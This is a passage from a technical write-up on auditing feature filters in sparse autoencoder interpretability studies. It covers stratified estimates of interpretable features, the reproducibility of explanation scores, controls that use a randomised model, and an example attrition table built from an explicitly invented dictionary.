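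$$\hat P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_h K_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_h K_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{m_h}\left(1-\frac{m_h}{K_h}\right)}$$

The last factor is zero for a stratum in which the researcher explained every feature, since nothing is left to estimate there.

The invented dictionary has 7,000 live features, of which the filter retains 2,800 and removes 200 as dense and 4,000 as rare. A researcher explains all the retained features and finds 2,100 interpretable, then explains all the dense ones and finds 50 interpretable. In a random sample of 200 rare features, 80 are interpretable, which suggests 1,600 of the 4,000 are. The estimated total is 3,750 interpretable features, or 54% of live features, with a 95% interval from 50% to 57%.

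Pooling all 3,200 explained features without weighting would give 2,230 interpretable ones, or 70%. That figure is much too high because the sample contains every retained feature but only one in 20 of the rare ones.

### A filter whose losses can be counted

The Boltz-1 study tested a filter based on *stability*, which measures whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. It used three SAEs trained from different random seeds, matched each feature in one SAE to its closest counterparts in the other two, and averaged the cosine similarities of their decoder directions. Features with an average below 0.5 failed the filter.

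Because they had judged all 141 features anyway, the losses are easy to count. The filter kept 17 features, of which nine (53%) were interpretable by the stricter criterion. Of the 124 it removed, eight (6.5%) were interpretable. Weighting the two groups by size gives back the true figure for the panel:

$$\frac{17}{141}\times 53\% + \frac{124}{141}\times 6.5\% \approx 12\%$$

A sample of 30 from the removed features would have missed all eight about one time in ten.

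Five of the 17 interpretable features fired at functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc, and the filter removed four of these. It kept six of the seven that responded broadly to one amino acid, but only three of the ten that needed a specific context. The percentages don't show these differences, so an auditor has to read the explanations from the removed strata as well as count them.

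When the researchers raised the cutoff from 0.35 to 0.70, the interpretable share of the retained set rose from 35% to 64%, while the share of interpretable features that the filter recovered fell from 71% to 29%. Both changed gradually, with no jump at 0.5, so the advantage of filtering didn't depend on one particular cutoff.

An earlier screen had removed nine of the 150 sampled features before scoring. The interpretable share of the full sample would be 11% if none of the nine were interpretable and 17% if all of them were. When a screen removes so few features, these limits may be informative enough without an audit.

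### How much scores change between runs

An audit compares the scores of retained and removed features, so the scores need to be reproducible. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their main SAEs had 16,384 and 65,536 features, with an average of 160 active per token. They changed one part of the process at a time:

- the corpus, which was the Pile (the mixed text used to train both SAEs), C4 web text, Wikipedia or source code from GitHub
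- the draw, meaning which ten examples they picked at random from a feature's 100 strongest, repeated five times
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, which was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases
- the design of the SAE, with three designs for each model

They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity* scores. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation. The score is high if the texts that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.

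To see whether features keep their scores when something changes, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across conditions. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely helps predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. By convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

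| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Most scores are robust to paraphrasing, but none is robust to a new draw of examples or a new corpus. A feature may legitimately score differently on source code than on Wikipedia, but the rankings also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

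The highest-scoring features also changed between draws. On Apertus, the ten features out of 159 with the best simulation scores in one draw shared about 0.6 features on average with the ten best in another, which is the overlap expected by chance. For detection scores, the overlap was also at chance on Apertus and about twice chance on Pythia. Fuzzing scores were more consistent, with an overlap of four to six times chance. A list of a dictionary's "most interpretable features" from a single run may therefore mostly reflect chance.

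Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation came from each source. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the design of the SAE for 2%. Design accounted for 3% or less in every other case except detection on Apertus, where it reached 15%, compared with 46% for the corpus. (Some percentages in the paper's main text differ from those in its full table, which are the ones given here, but the conclusion is the same.)

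The headline comparison sets the combined share of four pipeline choices against the share of one design choice, which favours the pipeline. But the corpus alone had a larger share than design for every score on both models. The five shares add up to about 100%, so they leave out differences between features and don't show the absolute size of any effect.

#### Why the draw matters so much

In all five draws, one Pythia feature got almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the variation comes from the texts used for testing, since the explanation hardly changed.

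They also say that average scores look stable and hide the instability of individual features. That is true for detection, whose average over Pythia's features stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws, but not for simulation, whose average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. On Apertus, the simulation averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, and the five draws ranked in the same order. Chance variation in individual features' scores would mostly cancel out in an average over 150 or more features, so something must have affected whole draws at once.

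The extreme results for simulation may be partly specific to this setup. The published prompt specifies one number per text instead of one per token, so each correlation may depend on only a few numbers. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, and chance is 0.5, so there is little real difference between features to measure. Other pipelines could be more stable, but their users would have to check that.

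Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking for this by repeating the scoring with several draws and requiring an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top lists of at least twice what chance would produce. None of their own four scores would pass. An audit can still compare the averages of two strata if both are scored with the same draws and the same kind of test texts, because an effect on the whole draw should shift both averages. Detection is the safest of the four scores to use.

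### A missing line in the checklist

The study also applied its own filter, counting a feature as active if its maximum activation on the corpus exceeded 0.1 for Pythia or 100 for Apertus, whose activations are much larger. Of 300 features sampled from the Pythia SAE, 258 had at least one activating example on the Pile, 236 on C4, 223 on source code and 215 on Wikipedia. The corpus comparison used only the 190 features that activated on all four corpora.

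On Apertus, the filter removed a much larger share of features. Of the 2,000 features the researchers sampled, 264 (13%) were active. Requiring ten activating examples would have cut these by another 51%, to 130. The researchers attribute the low number to sparsity, because an average feature fires on 0.24% of tokens, or less than once per 32-token sequence. But each corpus had 10,000 sequences, in which an average feature would fire about 780 times. The activation threshold of 100 or a large number of dead features is a more likely cause.

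Their reporting checklist has five fields: the corpus, how examples were sampled, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. A study could fill in all five without revealing that 87% of the sampled features never reached the explainer. (The scorer has no field either.) A sixth field, "Filter", could contain:

- each rule, its cutoff, and whether the researchers fixed it before scoring
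- the corpus, activation cutoff and unit behind each statistic
- the number of features before the filter and the number that each rule removed, separately for every SAE
- the number of removed features that the researchers explained, and how many were interpretable
- the number of retained features that ended up without a score

### The random-model control

A feature can pass all of these tests without showing anything about what a model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in one version, kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) in another, and used the model as it was before training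 as a third.

Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features sampled from each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

This is likely because a random network still preserves a lot of information about its input. If the word "the" always starts from the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature for it, and "the word *the*" accurately explains that feature. Heap and colleagues tested for such features by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, just as one can over image patches. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

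Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, which fits with those layers having more abstract features. It was generally lower in the random models, whose features didn't become more complex with depth.

Random models don't always score so well. Heap and colleagues point out that explanation scores did separate trained from random weights in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, and that another study recovered far more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. In their own experiments, random versions of the smaller Pythia models also scored lower. They argue that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn anything from training, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

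A score that measures how well an explanation predicts what artificially activating a feature does to the model's output may separate the two better. Paulo and colleagues found that the features of a trained SAE did better on this score than those of a randomly initialised SAE. This is a different control, since the language model itself was trained in both cases. Van der Ben and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for the finding that SAEs with good reconstruction and sparsity can still detect only a small part of the true features.

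To use this control in an audit, a researcher trains an SAE on a randomised copy of the model and runs the same filter, explainer and scorer on its features. The researcher should report the share of features retained and the share interpretable for both SAEs. The filter matters because it can remove different kinds of features from each. For example, a minimum frequency keeps a feature for a common word but may remove one that activates only in a rare context.

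The comparison also needs enough features. If 75% of retained features are interpretable in the trained model and 70% in the random one, detecting the difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would require about 1,250 features from each SAE.

### How strict the filter should be

In a browsing tool, a strict filter does little harm as long as users can switch it off. The removed features should still have entries with their stratum labels. For each interpretable feature, the stability filter reduced the number of features judged from 8.3 to 1.9 and the measured cost from $1.69 to $0.33. This doesn't include training the extra SAEs, which probably costs more than the $28.76 spent judging all 141 features.

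When the goal is to report an average score for an SAE, the filter should be as loose as possible. Ideally, it removes only features that can't be scored, and the report gives the estimate for all live features alongside the result for the retained set.

A comparison of SAEs should use the same rules, corpus and test texts for all of them, but the filter can still remove a different share of features from each. This can matter because the differences between designs can be small. On Pythia, the largest difference van der Ben and colleagues found was 0.44 standard deviations, between the simulation scores of a Matryoshka SAE and a standard one. The same two SAEs differed by 0.01 on fuzzing. A comparison should therefore include the estimates for the removed strata and use more than one draw.

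Filters on frequency, density or location are unsuitable when searching for rare or harmful behaviour, where missing a feature matters most. A random audit isn't enough either, since finding one particular feature among 4,000 would mean explaining nearly all of them. It is better to run the model on prompts that might trigger the behaviour and explain every feature that fires. Going by the $24 estimate, cost is rarely a good reason to skip any of these features, even if there are thousands.

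### A filled-in attrition table

For the invented dictionary, the researcher measured firing on 10 million tokens and fixed the cutoffs before scoring. The published counts could look like this.

| Stratum | Features | Share of all firings | Explained | Interpretable among those | Estimated interpretable in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead: no firings | 3,000 | 0% | 0 | none tested | 0 (none fired on a second corpus) |
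| Rare: 1 to 199 firings | 4,000 | 0.06% | 200 | 80 | 1,600 (1,340 to 1,860) |
| Dense: more than 10% of tokens | 200 | 88% | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Retained: all others | 2,800 | 12% | 2,800 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| All live features | 7,000 | 100% | 3,200 | 2,230 | 3,750, or 54% (50% to 57%) |
| Whole dictionary | 10,000 | 100% | 3,200 | 2,230 | 3,750, or 38% (35% to 40%) |

The zero for dead features is an assumption, because features that never fire on either corpus could still fire on other text. The bracketed ranges in the last column cover only sampling error, not errors by the explainer or scorer.

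Several signs in a table like this, or in the repeats with other settings, suggest that a filter has gone wrong:

- The sample from a removed stratum scores about as well as the retained set. The filter is then making the dictionary smaller without making it more interpretable.
- A slightly different cutoff changes the result a lot. This usually means that many features lie close to the cutoff.
- Many features change stratum on a second corpus, so the labels describe the text as much as the features.
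- One SAE or layer loses a much larger share than the others.
- The SAE from the randomised model does as well as the one from the trained model.
- Fewer features have scores than the retained set contains, which means that a second, unreported filter is at work.
- Features with well-established meanings are missing from the retained set. It helps to list a few before filtering. On GPT-2, for example, the list could include the feature for repetitive text that Gao and colleagues kept finding, which a 10% density cutoff would remove.
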